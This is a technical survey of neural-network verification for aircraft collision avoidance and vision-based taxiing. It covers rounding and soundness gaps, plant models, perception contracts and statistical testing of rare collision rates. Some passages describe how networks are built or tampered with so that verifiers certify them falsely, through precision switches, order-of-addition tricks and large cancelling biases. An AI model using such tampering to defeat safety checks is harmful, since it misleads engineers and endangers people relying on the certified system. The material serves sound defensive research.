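Engineers usually convert a trained network to a standard file format, ONNX, before verifying it. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, the conversion is largely manual and nobody verifies it. The format also doesn't specify the order of additions. The software that runs the file may choose among several algorithms, merge layers, or divide a sum among many processors. The same file can therefore produce different outputs for the same input on two computers, or on one computer at different times.

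In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) separate two meanings of "sound". A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output that exact arithmetic would give. It is practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed network can produce. They proved that interval arithmetic, even with careful rounding, can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. Interval arithmetic is practically sound if the verifier adds in the same order as the deployed network and uses the same precision and rounding. If the order is unknown, the verifier would have to find the worst-case order, a problem that Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard.

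Researchers tested existing verifiers with networks built to behave differently on different computers. They started with a classifier of handwritten digits that was 98.11 percent accurate and added a node that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. Further weights use this value to switch the classifier to wrong answers in a chosen format. In that format, its accuracy fell to 0.11 percent on ordinary images with no special pattern.

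The outputs of three more networks depend on the order of addition. The hardest of these networks to detect adds 512 ones, then adds a number so large that adding 1 to it doesn't change it, then subtracts that number. Calculating in that order gives 512. If the computer starts with the large number, adding the ones leaves it unchanged, and the result is 0.

| Network | What switches it to wrong answers | Verifier set-ups that missed this, of 10 |
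|---|---|---|
| Precision | 32-bit instead of 64-bit arithmetic, or the reverse | 10 |
| Order 1 | many different orders of addition | 0 |
| Order 2 | orders that add the large number early | 6 |
| Order 3 | very few orders | 10 |

The ten set-ups cover eight verifiers, including MIPVerify and β-CROWN. Four set-ups detected Order 2, which Szász and colleagues attribute to luck, such as unusually wide bounds. Order 3 never gave wrong answers in the eight environments they tried, so it exposes a gap in the verifiers but is not a working attack. Order 1 did work as an attack on a graphics processor with PyTorch, where it misclassified images processed one at a time but classified them correctly in batches of ten.

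The precision result is the most relevant for an aircraft, because a team could easily verify a network in 64-bit arithmetic on a workstation and then fly it in 32-bit arithmetic.

### When an attacker chooses the weights

Rounding is a minor problem for most networks that nobody has tampered with. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) examined a formally verified robustness checker that computes with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own. On three ordinary image classifiers, a search found no test image for which the checker's claim was false at the usual tolerances. It found false claims only for specially constructed images and tolerances of about two millionths or less.

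Murray then altered the digit classifier by adding one million to the bias of every node in the last hidden layer and adjusting the output layer's biases to cancel it. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. In 32-bit arithmetic, the million takes up most of the available digits, and the rounding errors become large compared with the scores. Accuracy on the test images fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the checker still reported that the network was robust around 9,549 of 10,000 images. At least 24 of those results were false. For the other two classifiers, altered in the same way, at least 204 (2.5 percent) and 370 (7.9 percent) of the robustness results were false.

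A safety analysis can often treat harmful rounding errors as unlikely. That assumption fails in a security analysis, because a supplier or an intruder with access to the file could choose weights that make such errors likely. Good test results do not rule this out, just as they do not rule out a hidden trigger. Checking for very large weights that cancel each other would expose Murray's networks, but an attacker could probably disguise such weights.

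### From sensor readings to advisories

Ordinary code surrounds the network. In ACAS Xu, this code picks one of the 45 networks, converts and scales the five inputs, and selects the advisory with the lowest score. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* divides the full argument into three proofs. A verifier supplies only the first, that the network satisfies its formula. The second shows that the network together with the conversions satisfies the constraint in physical terms, and the third shows that the whole program is then correct.

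If an intruder is 1,600 feet ahead but the sensor reports meters, the network receives 488, which is outside the formula's range of 1,500 to 1,800 feet for an intruder directly ahead. The proof is still correct, but it does not apply to this encounter. Picking the wrong network can also make the proof inapplicable, since it covers only 42 of the 45 networks.

If "clear of conflict" and "weak left" tie for the lowest score, the code selects one of them. Unless it always selects "weak left", the query must also count a tie as a violation.

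Scaling is linear, so engineers can add it to the network as an extra layer and verify both together. Some competition benchmarks also build the plant's equations into the network file. Vehicle, a specification language, lets engineers write the conversions into the constraint and generates the verifier's query from that constraint.

### The plant model

A verifier cannot check from its input files whether the equations describe the real aircraft. Suppose the modeled aircraft starts turning at 3 degrees per second as soon as it receives an advisory. At 200 feet per second, it is 512 feet to the side of its original track after ten seconds. If the real aircraft takes two seconds to respond, it is only 330 feet to the side by then. If an intruder is flying straight down that track, this difference can determine whether the two aircraft stay 500 feet apart.

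Bak and Tran assumed an instant response. This assumption makes the collisions they found more convincing, but it weakens a proof of safety, including their own proof for fast aircraft.

Engineers can include the error in the proof by replacing the plant equation x′ = f(x, u) with

x′ = f(x, u) + w, where |w| ≤ W

The proof then has to hold for every permitted error w, as the one-variable proof did for W = 0.3. A larger W makes the result more credible but harder to prove. In the study by Irfan and colleagues, a small uncertainty in the turn rates was enough to lose the guarantee.

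The closed-loop proof depends on W, which has to be estimated from measurements. Flight tests show only the largest error that occurred during them, which may be smaller than the largest possible error, especially with ice on the wings or a worn actuator.

### The formula

A verifier's query describes a violation, so whoever writes it has to negate the constraint. Reversing one inequality by mistake can make the verifier prove the wrong statement. If an input's lower limit is set above its upper limit, no input meets the condition and the verifier reports every constraint as proved.

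Two quick checks catch many such mistakes. The engineer can confirm that a known encounter lies inside the input ranges, and can run the verifier on a claim known to be false over the same ranges. If the verifier proves the false claim, the query is wrong. Reading the query file is not always practical, because a robustness query for one image with 792 inputs can be thousands of lines long. The formal grammar and type checks in version 2.0 of the query language will reject a malformed query but will not detect a wrong number.

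### Remedies and their costs

The simplest protection against rounding is to prove the constraint with a margin. The engineer proves that some turn scores lower than "clear of conflict" by at least η. If rounding changes each score by less than η/2, that turn still scores lower in the deployed network. Some constraints that hold in exact arithmetic will fail this stricter test.

Finding a reliable bound on the rounding is harder. Outward rounding, in which the verifier rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, keeps the bounds valid despite rounding in the verifier's own calculations. To cover rounding in the deployed network too, the verifier has to add allowances, which can become so large that few proofs succeed. Murray tested GPUPoly, an existing verifier, on a classifier of small color photographs. In exact arithmetic, it proved robustness for 41 percent of the test images, counting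 only correctly classified ones. With allowances for 32-bit rounding, this fell to 3 percent. Murray's own method bounds the total rounding error in the scores instead of adding an allowance at every step. With this method, the share proved robust fell from 36 to 28 percent on the photographs and by only 0.1 percentage points on handwritten digits. The method correctly certified nothing for the three altered networks.

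Neither method lost any proofs in 64-bit arithmetic. Storing the 45 ACAS Xu networks at that precision would take about 4.8 megabytes instead of 2.4, far below the 120 megabytes available. Rounding errors would be much smaller but would not disappear, and an attacker could choose larger biases to compensate.

Engineers can also fix the order of addition and have the verifier use the same order. This prevents some parallel computing, and a new processor or library may invalidate the proof. For networks as small as these, a plain loop on one processor core may be fast enough.

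Integers avoid the problem of order because their sum is the same in any order, as long as it fits in the available memory. A quantized network uses small integers, typically 8-bit, instead of fractions. It may be less accurate than the original, and because it is a different network, it needs its own proof. That proof requires a specialized verifier, since mainstream verifiers work with real numbers.

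Against bugs in the verifier, the best protection is a proof certificate, a record of the proof that a much simpler program can check. Take the constraint y ≤ 1.5 for the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and call the two ReLU values A and B. In the case x ≥ 0, A = x and B = 0. The certificate tells the checker to add two equations:

(y − A − B = 0) + (A − x = 0) gives y − x − B = 0

A violation needs y > 1.5, but x is at most 1 and B is 0, so the left side would be more than 0.5 and could not be 0, which rules out this case. The case x ≤ 0 works the same way. A full certificate lists every split and, for each final case, the multiples of the equations to add.

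*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced proof certificates for the verifier Marabou. If rounding leads Marabou to a false proof, the check fails and the user gets a warning. A checker can have bugs too, so Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote one that uses exact arithmetic and proved its core correct (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, 2024). It is slower than the original checker, and they have not yet proved all of it correct.

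Certificates can be extremely large, and there may be no general way to keep them short. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that removes unnecessary steps, which made certificates 37 to 82 percent smaller but verification 7 to 20 percent slower. Certificates also restrict which shortcuts a verifier may use. Some verifiers gain speed by analyzing a simplified network, which existing certificates did not support. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes adding a second proof that the simplified network covers everything the original can do. The organizers of VNN-COMP want to require certificates eventually. Even a correct certificate does not account for how the aircraft's computer rounds numbers.

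The most direct remedy is to verify the deployed program itself. Researchers have translated networks into C code and applied general software verifiers, which model floating point exactly. Murray reports that a benchmark of such programs includes networks with up to 170,000 weights and biases, but that the verifiers solve few of its problems. The compiler that turns the C code into the final binary may also reorder operations. *TorchLean* (2026) uses a single definition of the network, written in the proof assistant Lean, to run the network, verify it and check certificates. Its proofs do not cover the fast routines that do the arithmetic on real hardware.

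### What a verification report must state

An assessor should expect every item below. Without items 4 to 8, a result about a network supports only the claim that the constraint holds for one network file in exact arithmetic.

1. The original constraint, the formula, and what the formula leaves out.
2. The query files and a digital fingerprint of the network file, which must match the file on the aircraft.
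3. The verifier, its version and settings, and a list of the queries that it proved, refuted or left undecided.
4. Whether a separate program checked the proofs, and which parts of that program are themselves unproved.
5. The number format and rounding rules in the verifier and on the aircraft, and the margin that covers the difference.
6. The aircraft's processor and software versions, and whether the order of operations is fixed.
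7. Who trained the network, and who could have changed its weights since.
8. The code before and after the network, including units, network selection and ties, and how engineers checked it.
9. For a closed-loop proof, the plant equations, the time step, the error bound W, and the measurements behind it.
10. The changes that void the result, such as retraining, a new compiler or a different processor.

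## Constraints on camera images and other sensor data

The constraint "the aircraft stays on the taxiway in any weather" covers every picture the camera could take of a taxiway, including pictures with wet or dry pavement, low sun, skid marks or a shadow across the centerline. A verifier needs a formula for that set of pictures, and nobody has one. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) describes the same difficulty for cars. "All images with a car 5 meters ahead" is not a precise set, because an image also depends on the car's appearance, the weather and what else is on the road.

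Requiring a constraint to hold "in any weather" matters in practice because a network's accuracy can change with the lighting. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) tested TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading from pictures of the taxiway. Its heading estimates were correct for 91.25 percent of bright images but only 53.87 percent of dark ones.

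Engineers therefore prove a weaker claim, which can be that the constraint holds for small changes to one image, for small movements of the camera, or for every image that a trained image generator can produce. They can also leave images out of the proof and assume a limit on the error in the network's estimate.

### Pixel changes around one photograph

The most limited of these constraints is local robustness around one photograph, in which every pixel may vary by up to ε. If the network estimates a position, the estimate must not move by more than a stated distance. Pixel brightness usually has 256 levels, so ε = 1/255 means one level up or down.

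Kaulen and colleagues describe the image benchmarks in the yearly verifier competition. These four show the range:

| Benchmark | Weights and biases | Input values | Permitted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, photographs of objects | 138 million | 150,528 | from one pixel to all of them |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | all pixels, by up to 15 levels |
| Vision transformers, small photographs | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | all pixels, by 1/255 |
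| MetaRoom, objects in a room | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | camera shift of about 0.00001 m or turn of 0.00025° |

Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate the patches to each other, are hard to verify. The benchmark's designers therefore limited their two networks to two or three layers and replaced one type of layer with a simpler one. These networks classify only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly.

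A proof at ε = 1/255 covers one photograph and every version of it in which each pixel changes by at most one brightness level. It doesn't cover the photograph that the camera takes a meter further along the taxiway. A larger ε doesn't solve the problem. A passing cloud might darken every pixel by 30 levels, but an ε large enough to include that also includes every pattern of specks and stripes up to 30 levels strong. Clouds don't produce those patterns, but some of them will probably cause errors, so the proof can fail even if the network handles clouds correctly.

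*Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) uses blends of images instead of a box. If x₀ is the original photograph and x₁ a darkened copy, the proof covers

x = (1 − a)x₀ + a·x₁, for every a between 0 and 1

Blends of an image and a darkened copy include every degree of darkening in between, but no images with specks. Blends of several altered copies can represent changes in contrast, motion blur, weather or dust on the lens. They can't represent a change of viewpoint, because blending two views gives a double exposure rather than the view from halfway between.

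### Small movements of the camera

MetaRoom, the last benchmark in the table, starts with a dense three-dimensional scan of a room. Its designers computed the picture from each camera position within a range of 0.00001 meters and recorded the lowest and highest value of every pixel. The verifier checks that the network recognizes the object in every picture within those limits. An aircraft taxiing at 5 meters per second travels 0.00001 meters in two millionths of a second. Ladner and colleagues kept the benchmark in the 2026 competition, still with camera movements they call tiny.

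*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) presents a method for verifying networks under larger camera movements. It uses the formula that relates two views of a flat surface, such as a runway. The test case was a network that tells the pilot whether the runway is visible. The method certified 16 percent of the test images for camera shifts of 10 centimeters, and 1 percent for rotations of 1 degree. These figures are too low for a camera on a wing that flexes, but the network had not been trained for robustness, and such training might raise them.

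A proof of this kind covers only one scene under one lighting condition. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) samples positions and angles of a robot's camera within 1 millimeter and 1 degree of the correct ones, and derives a bound that holds with a chosen probability rather than with certainty.

### The taxiing study

A more ambitious approach replaces the camera with a second network, a generator, that produces the image from the aircraft's state and a few numbers representing everything else that affects the image. Connecting the generator's output to the controller's input makes one network that turns the state and those numbers into a steering command. The set of inputs is again a box, so an ordinary verifier can search it.

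Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, developed this approach for a taxiing aircraft. (This is Sydney Katz; Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.) A Cessna 208B taxis along a runway at 5 meters per second with a camera on its right wing. The controller network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centerline, in meters, and its heading error θ, in degrees. The steering angle is then

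φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

The proof took four steps:

1. The team collected 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator, with p between −11 and 11 meters and θ between −30 and 30 degrees. They reduced each one to 8 × 16 gray pixels, the format that the controller reads.
2. They trained the generator against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell drawn pictures from the simulator's. Besides p and θ, the generator has two latent variables, numbers with no fixed meaning that account for differences between pictures taken in the same state, such as how much of a centerline dash is visible.
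3. They trained a smaller ReLU network to copy the generator, because most verifiers could not handle the original type.
4. They divided the states into 128 × 128 cells, 16,384 in all. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering angle over every state in the cell and every value of the latent variables. The equations of motion then gave the cells that the aircraft could reach next.

The proof succeeded for most of the runway, whose edges are 10 meters from the centerline. An aircraft that starts anywhere between the edges with a reasonably small heading error stays on the runway. The result was inconclusive for an aircraft that is near an edge and pointing outward, probably because it has no time to turn. The team also proved that an aircraft starting within 10 degrees of the runway's direction reaches a small region around the centerline within 16 seconds and stays there.

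Cai and colleagues later analyzed the same system with tighter bounds. Repeating the original method gave a final region of 661 cells, and their method reduced it to 240, about 1.5 percent of the grid. The joined network has since become a competition benchmark. It has 203,000 weights and biases but only four inputs instead of 128 pixels, so input splitting is practical.

### Whether the generator can stand in for the camera

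The proof covers only images the generator can produce, which resemble those from a 200-meter stretch of one simulated runway. Sydney Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work, so the proof does not cover all weather conditions. One of the generators they discarded produced only images of the gaps between the centerline dashes. A proof using that generator would have been formally correct but would have applied only to a runway with no dashes.

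They also narrowed the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8 after the first verification results, because the generator often produced flawed images at the extremes. This change is sensible, but it means those results partly determined which images the proof covers.

To measure the gap, the team used a verifier to find, for each of the 10,000 training pictures, the closest picture the generator can produce. For the generator they chose, the worst match differed by a slight tilt in the line at the runway's edge. The generator is unlikely to reproduce any training picture exactly, so the proof may not strictly cover even those. The proof would cover them if it allowed the pixels of each generated picture to vary by a small amount, provided the verifier could still complete it. The team proposed this but did not try it.

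*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses a generator whose latent variables are physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range. An assessor can therefore tell which conditions the proof covers, which is not possible when the range is ±0.8 on a variable with no physical meaning. The generator also reproduces images more accurately. On taxiing images not used in training, a version with 231,000 weights and biases scored 0.904 for structural similarity (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.849 for the small generator in the original study.

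Akinwande and colleagues' proofs concern a car that must brake for an obstacle, starting up to 60 meters away at up to 30 meters per second. They have not yet repeated the taxiing proof. Cai and colleagues had left 38 percent of 10,000 starting cells undecided in the braking problem. Using the same generator, Akinwande and colleagues decided all of them, proving 6,536 safe and refuting 3,464, in 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. Most of the refutations result from the car's limited braking, not from the network. Even if the car brakes fully from the start, at 7.93 meters per second squared in this model, it hits the obstacle from about 32 percent of the starting states. For a color version of the problem, with their own generator, Akinwande and colleagues have decided just over 80 percent of the cells so far.

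Physical latent variables make the claim easier to interpret, and better images make it more believable, but neither establishes how the generator relates to a real camera. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their generator on simulated images, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates it to the camera it replaces. Cai and colleagues defend the approach more modestly, as an analysis that goes beyond simulations and tests. That seems fair, because the proof covers every image the generator can produce, in every order, including unlucky sequences that random simulation would almost never produce. An assessor should record the result as a proof about the controller and a named generator, and list the evidence for the generator separately.

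### Assuming a limit on the error

The fourth approach needs no model of the images. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) write the perception network's output as the true value plus an error. If the error has a known limit, the closed-loop proof can treat it like any other bounded disturbance. The size of the perception network then no longer matters, and the sensor need not be a camera. One of their two test systems is a small racing car that navigates with lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

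Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, call such an assumption a perception contract. It assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates, and it has two conditions:

- conformance: in every state and environment that the contract covers, the network's estimate lies in M(x)
- correctness: if the controller receives any estimate in M(x), the system stays in a chosen set of safe states

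Engineers prove correctness, which involves only the controller and the plant. They check conformance on data because a proof would require a formula for the camera images, which they don't have.

For the taxiing aircraft, let p be the true distance from the centerline and let the network's estimate be wrong by at most e meters. Suppose that the steering moves the aircraft back by a fifth of the estimated distance each second, while wind and slow steering push it up to 1 meter off. Then

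p′ = p − 0.2(p + error) + push

|p′| ≤ 0.8|p| + 0.2e + 1

The aircraft must stay within 8 meters of the centerline. If |p| ≤ 8 now, then |p′| ≤ 7.4 + 0.2e, which is at most 8 if e ≤ 3. The same calculation applies every second, so the aircraft stays on the taxiway as long as its estimates are never off by more than 3 meters. If the push were smaller, the proof would still hold with a somewhat larger error.

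Analyzing the real steering equations requires a closed-loop tool, but the formula for φ already limits the position error that a proof can allow. The aircraft runs straight when 0.74p + 0.44θ, computed from the estimated position and heading, is zero. A constant position error of e meters therefore leaves it running parallel to the centerline, e meters to one side, and each degree of constant heading error adds about 0.6 meters to that offset. No proof for this steering rule can allow a position error of more than 8 meters.

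A single number e is often stricter than necessary. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) worked with Boeing on a simplified model of taxiing with TaxiNet. They let the estimates be arbitrarily wrong and then computed exactly which sequences of estimates keep the aircraft within 8 meters of the centerline and 35 degrees of its direction. If the aircraft is more than 2.7 meters to one side and pointing outward by more than about 12 degrees, the network may report that the aircraft is near the centerline or that it is pointing roughly straight ahead, but not both. Either mistake alone still leads to a safe steering command.

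### Turning the limit into a constraint to check

The proof leaves a new constraint to check: *for every picture in the operating domain, the estimated position is within 3 meters of the true one.* Nobody can prove this either, because it still covers all those pictures. But it is much easier to test than the original constraint, because a single picture with a surveyed position can reveal a violation without an aircraft taxiing off the pavement. Tests cannot rule out errors larger than 3 meters, so engineers also have to estimate how often they occur.

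Contracts tend to break in the parts that have not been tested. Miao and colleagues collected 45 simulated driving scenarios in which errors by the perception networks led to a violation. They learned from data which true states could have produced each estimate, and had the car act as if the most dangerous of these were the true one. This prevented the violation in 33 scenarios. They suspect that in the other 12 the true state lay outside the set they had learned.

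In operation, the aircraft can compare the estimate with an independent position from satellite navigation, if that is accurate enough, or with earlier estimates. At 5 meters per second and at most 35 degrees from the taxiway's direction, the aircraft moves less than 2.9 meters sideways in a second. If two estimates a second apart differ by more than 8.9 meters, at least one was therefore more than 3 meters off. Comparing successive estimates misses an error that builds up slowly or stays constant. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a perception network also be able to output "unknown", so that the controller does not have to treat every estimate as a measurement.

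If no useful limit always holds, engineers can use probabilities instead. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues replaced the camera and TaxiNet with a table of how often each true state leads to each estimate, measured on a set of images. The analysis then gives a probability of leaving the taxiway. Watson and colleagues use a separate table for each lighting condition, since a table that mixes bright and dark images doesn't describe either condition well.

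Engineers also have to test the 3-meter limit separately in rain, in fog, at night and in low sun. If it holds only in daylight, the proof supports taxiing only in daylight, and they have to remove "in any weather" from the constraint.

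## Testing constraints stated as probabilities

Whether a network meets the constraint "fewer than one collision in a million encounters" depends on the distribution of encounters, meaning how often each kind occurs. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) lists simulated collision rates for TCAS, the system on today's airliners, and for a version of ACAS Xa, the ACAS X variant designed to replace it directly. Each row gives results for the same software on a different set of encounters.

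| Set of encounters | Number simulated | Near mid-air collisions per million, TCAS | Same, ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM, based on US radar records | 5,956,128 | 218 | 174 |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 436 | 363 |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 41,060 | 18,730 |

Aircraft using ACAS Xa collide more than a hundred times as often in the last set of encounters as in the first. Both rates can be correct, so a target collision rate cannot be tested unless it specifies a set of encounters.

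### What to settle before the first run

Engineers have to fix four things in advance:

- the distribution: which speeds, maneuvers and sensor errors occur, and how often
- the failure criterion: for a near mid-air collision, less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically at any moment, including moments between the one-second advisories
- the confidence level: how often a network that misses the target may pass anyway, commonly 5 percent
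- the stopping rule: how many runs to make, and what to do after a collision

If a team retrains and retests a network until it passes, the pass means little unless the team also reports its failed attempts. Suppose the test requires a run without collisions, and an inadequate network passes it 5 percent of the time. If every retrained network is as inadequate as the last, the chance that at least one of 14 passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51 percent.

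### How many clean runs a claim needs

If each encounter is an independent draw from the distribution and ends in a collision with probability p, then n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, engineers look for the p at which this equals 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

If a controller passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure probability p is at most about 3/n. With any larger p, it would pass all n tests less than 5 percent of the time. The bound comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, using the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

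A test with 1.5 million clean runs therefore supports a claim of at most about two collisions per million encounters. The target of one in a million needs 3 million clean runs, and one in a billion needs about 3 billion. If each encounter took a minute and an aircraft flew them one after another, 3 billion would take 5,700 years.

### When some runs end in a collision

A collision doesn't have to end the test if the plan allows for it. With k collisions in n runs, the upper limit p on the collision probability is the solution of

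Σ (n choose j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summed over j = 0, 1, …, k

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer collisions. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses this exact bound as its baseline. For k = 0, the bound reduces to the formula for runs without collisions.

| Collisions seen | Runs needed to support "at most one in a million" |
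|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5 million |
| 10 | 17.0 million |

For a two-sided 95 percent interval, engineers find the upper limit by replacing 0.05 with 0.025 in the equation above. They find the lower limit by solving for the collision rate at which the probability of k or more collisions is 0.025. For 17 collisions in 1.5 million runs, the interval is 6.6 to 18.1 collisions per million.

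Such intervals also help in comparing controllers. For the improved networks of Julian and colleagues, the interval runs from about 1.38 to 1.53 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters. The lookup table's rate of 1.472 lies inside it, so the networks' slightly lower rate does not show that they are safer.

### Tests that can stop at any time

The formulas above assume that nobody stops early because the results look good. A sequential test removes this restriction. It keeps a score that starts at 1, and each run multiplies the score by

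1 + λ(p₀ − X)

where p₀ is the target, X is 1 after a collision and 0 otherwise, and λ is a stake between 0 and 1 that the team chooses before the run. If the true collision probability is p₀ or higher, this factor averages at most 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The team can stop as soon as the score reaches 20 and claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the network meets the target.

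For a target of one in a million, a stake of 1 requires 3 million clean runs, as before, but a single collision reduces the score to almost zero. With a stake of 0.5, a collision only halves the score, but the test requires 6 million clean runs, plus about 1.4 million more for each collision.

The method assumes that the distribution stays the same during the test. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle during operation to detect when a learned certificate no longer fits the system's behavior. The calculation took 0.43 milliseconds per step on a learned robot controller.

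### The case against ultra-low failure rates

The requirement most often quoted for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive, because it still leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

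In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for such rates. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight runs for an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

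Repairing faults as they appear does not shorten testing enough, because the common faults appear first and the remaining ones are increasingly rare. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the fault record of an experimental program to the point where the program would meet the target. The 23rd fault, the last one that had to be removed, would alone take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine a prior belief with the test results. For an observer with no prior opinion, the probability that a system survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

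t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A thousand clean hours therefore justify only even odds on the next thousand.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest safety level, but also states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Prior evidence

Engineers know before testing how a system was built and how similar ones have performed, but Littlewood and Strigini doubt that this knowledge helps much. If a development method has succeeded in all of n projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the chance that the next one fails is still 1 in 12.

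*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains a more careful way to use prior knowledge, called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 80 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. The calculation uses the least favorable prior distribution that fits this belief. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that, if prior confidence is already fairly high, the method could reduce the required testing to a feasible amount.

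A simple case shows how large the saving is. Suppose the assessor is 80 percent sure that the collision probability is practically zero, perhaps because of a closed-loop proof. The least favorable assumption puts the other 20 percent just above the target b. After n clean runs, the confidence that the network meets the target is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2(1 − b)ⁿ)

This reaches 95 percent when n is about 1.6/b. A target of one in a billion then takes 1.6 billion clean runs instead of 3 billion, or about 750 million with 90 percent prior confidence. These reductions are far too small to make up a shortfall of several orders of magnitude, unless the assessor was almost convinced before the test.

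*Safety Case Templates* stresses that results count only for the version of the software that produced them. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines logs that record a failure but not whether it was, for example, a missed alarm or a false one. Claims based on these logs can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to use the logs cautiously. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes giving old evidence less weight when operating conditions change, instead of accepting or discarding all of it.

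### Faster tests

The other reply is to simulate faster than real time. Butler and Finelli rejected this for flight control. Real-time software tends to use the full capacity of its computer, so a test takes about as long as the real operation. Someone also has to determine whether each answer is right.

Neither objection applies strongly to a small collision-avoidance network, because the network runs very quickly on modern hardware and a program can measure the distance between two simulated aircraft. Bak and Tran simulated 300 million encounters for a single comparison. Ten times as many would be enough to support a claim of at most one violation per billion encounters, if no run violated the constraint.

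That claim would hold only for the simulator. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. The limit is then how far one can trust the simulation and the program that judges the results. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simulator leaves out a fatal condition, such as ice on the wings, more runs will not reduce that chance. They also rejected a fixed numerical limit for all software, because the achievable claim depends on the system and the evidence.

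### What random simulation found in ACAS Xu

A large random test can miss collisions, as Bak and Tran's 300 million simulated encounters show. They had already found collisions by searching backward from the collision states and wanted to know whether simulation would have found them too. They started the intruder just outside the system's range, drew the angles and speeds uniformly from the full operating range, and added no sensor noise. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters in level flight and another 100 batches of the same size with changing altitude.

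In level flight, each batch contained 17.07 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. With changing altitude, the average was 0.07 per batch, or about one in 21 million. Because collisions are so rare in the second case, the chance that a team running one batch would see none is e^−0.07, or 93 percent.

The team's statistical claim of at most two collisions in a million would be correct, since the actual rate is about 0.05 in a million. The team would be wrong only if it also concluded that the aircraft never collides.

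The random runs also gave a misleading picture of which speeds are dangerous. In the level-flight collisions they found, the unmanned aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 882. With changing altitude, the corresponding speeds were 343 and 964. An engineer who relied on the random runs might have concluded that a minimum speed of 500 feet per second would prevent collisions.

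These rates do not predict collisions in real traffic, because uniform sampling produces extreme combinations of speeds far more often than they occur in flight.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling runs more of the dangerous encounters and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the probability of encounter x in the real distribution and q(x) its probability in the test, each collision counts with the weight

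w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

The estimated collision probability is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

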